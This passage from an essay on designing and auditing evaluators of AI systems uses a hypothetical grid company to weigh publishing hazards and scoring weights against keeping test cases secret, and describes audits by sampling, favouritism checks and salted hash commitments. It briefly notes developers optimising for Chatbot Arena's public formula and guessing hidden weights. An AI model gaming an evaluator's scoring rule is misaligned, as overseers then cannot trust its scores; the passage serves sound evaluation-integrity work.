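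Truong and colleagues consider secrecy easier to maintain for human tests, because people remember little and rarely spread what they remember. The candidates who shared GRE questions online are a counterexample, but secrecy is still harder to maintain with AI systems, because developers can record every question their systems receive.

The grid company would publish the hazards its evaluator tests, the weather archive and simulator it uses, and how it generates cases. The company would keep the random draws and the list of weak transformers private. It could also publish a study of how well the evaluator's scores have predicted real outages. The study would reveal wrong acceptances but almost no wrong rejections, because the company carries out only the schedules it accepts.

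It is harder to decide whether to publish the scoring rule. Truong and colleagues would hide it, and they point out that Chatbot Arena's public rating formula encourages developers to optimise for it. But if the grid company hides its weights for cost and reliability, honest developers will guess them wrongly, as the applicants did in the lending example. The company should therefore publish the weights and keep the cases secret.

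A public design also shows planners the evaluator's systematic gaps, such as the missing April ice. A company that can't repair them quickly takes a real risk by publishing, so it might first show the design to a small group of outside experts.

### Auditing the evaluator

The public can't tell whether private cases match a published design, so someone independent has to check. Truong and colleagues report that outside experts continually review the SAT, while Scale AI had only planned such a review for SEAL.

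An auditor can find common errors without reading all 10,000 cases. If 2% of them are faulty, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty case. But a sample can't reveal hazards that the cases leave out. The auditor should therefore list hazards before seeing the cases, then check whether the evaluator includes each one.

To test for favouritism, the auditor can submit the same schedule under several developers' names. A simulator should score it the same every time, but human judges might not. This check would not detect test cases that favour one client's methods, so the auditor should also find out who chose the cases and who paid for them.

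The company can also publish a hash of its cases and scoring code before the first query. If the auditor later computes the same hash, the company hasn't changed them. The company should add a long random number to this material before computing the hash. Otherwise, a developer who knows the generator could find a short seed by trying every possible one and checking the result against the hash.

An auditor that sees the cases can leak them, and may have clients of its own. The grid company should choose one that doesn't advise any developer, and publish who pays for the audit. It should also publish the auditor's general findings, but hold back the details of any gap until the company has fixed that gap.
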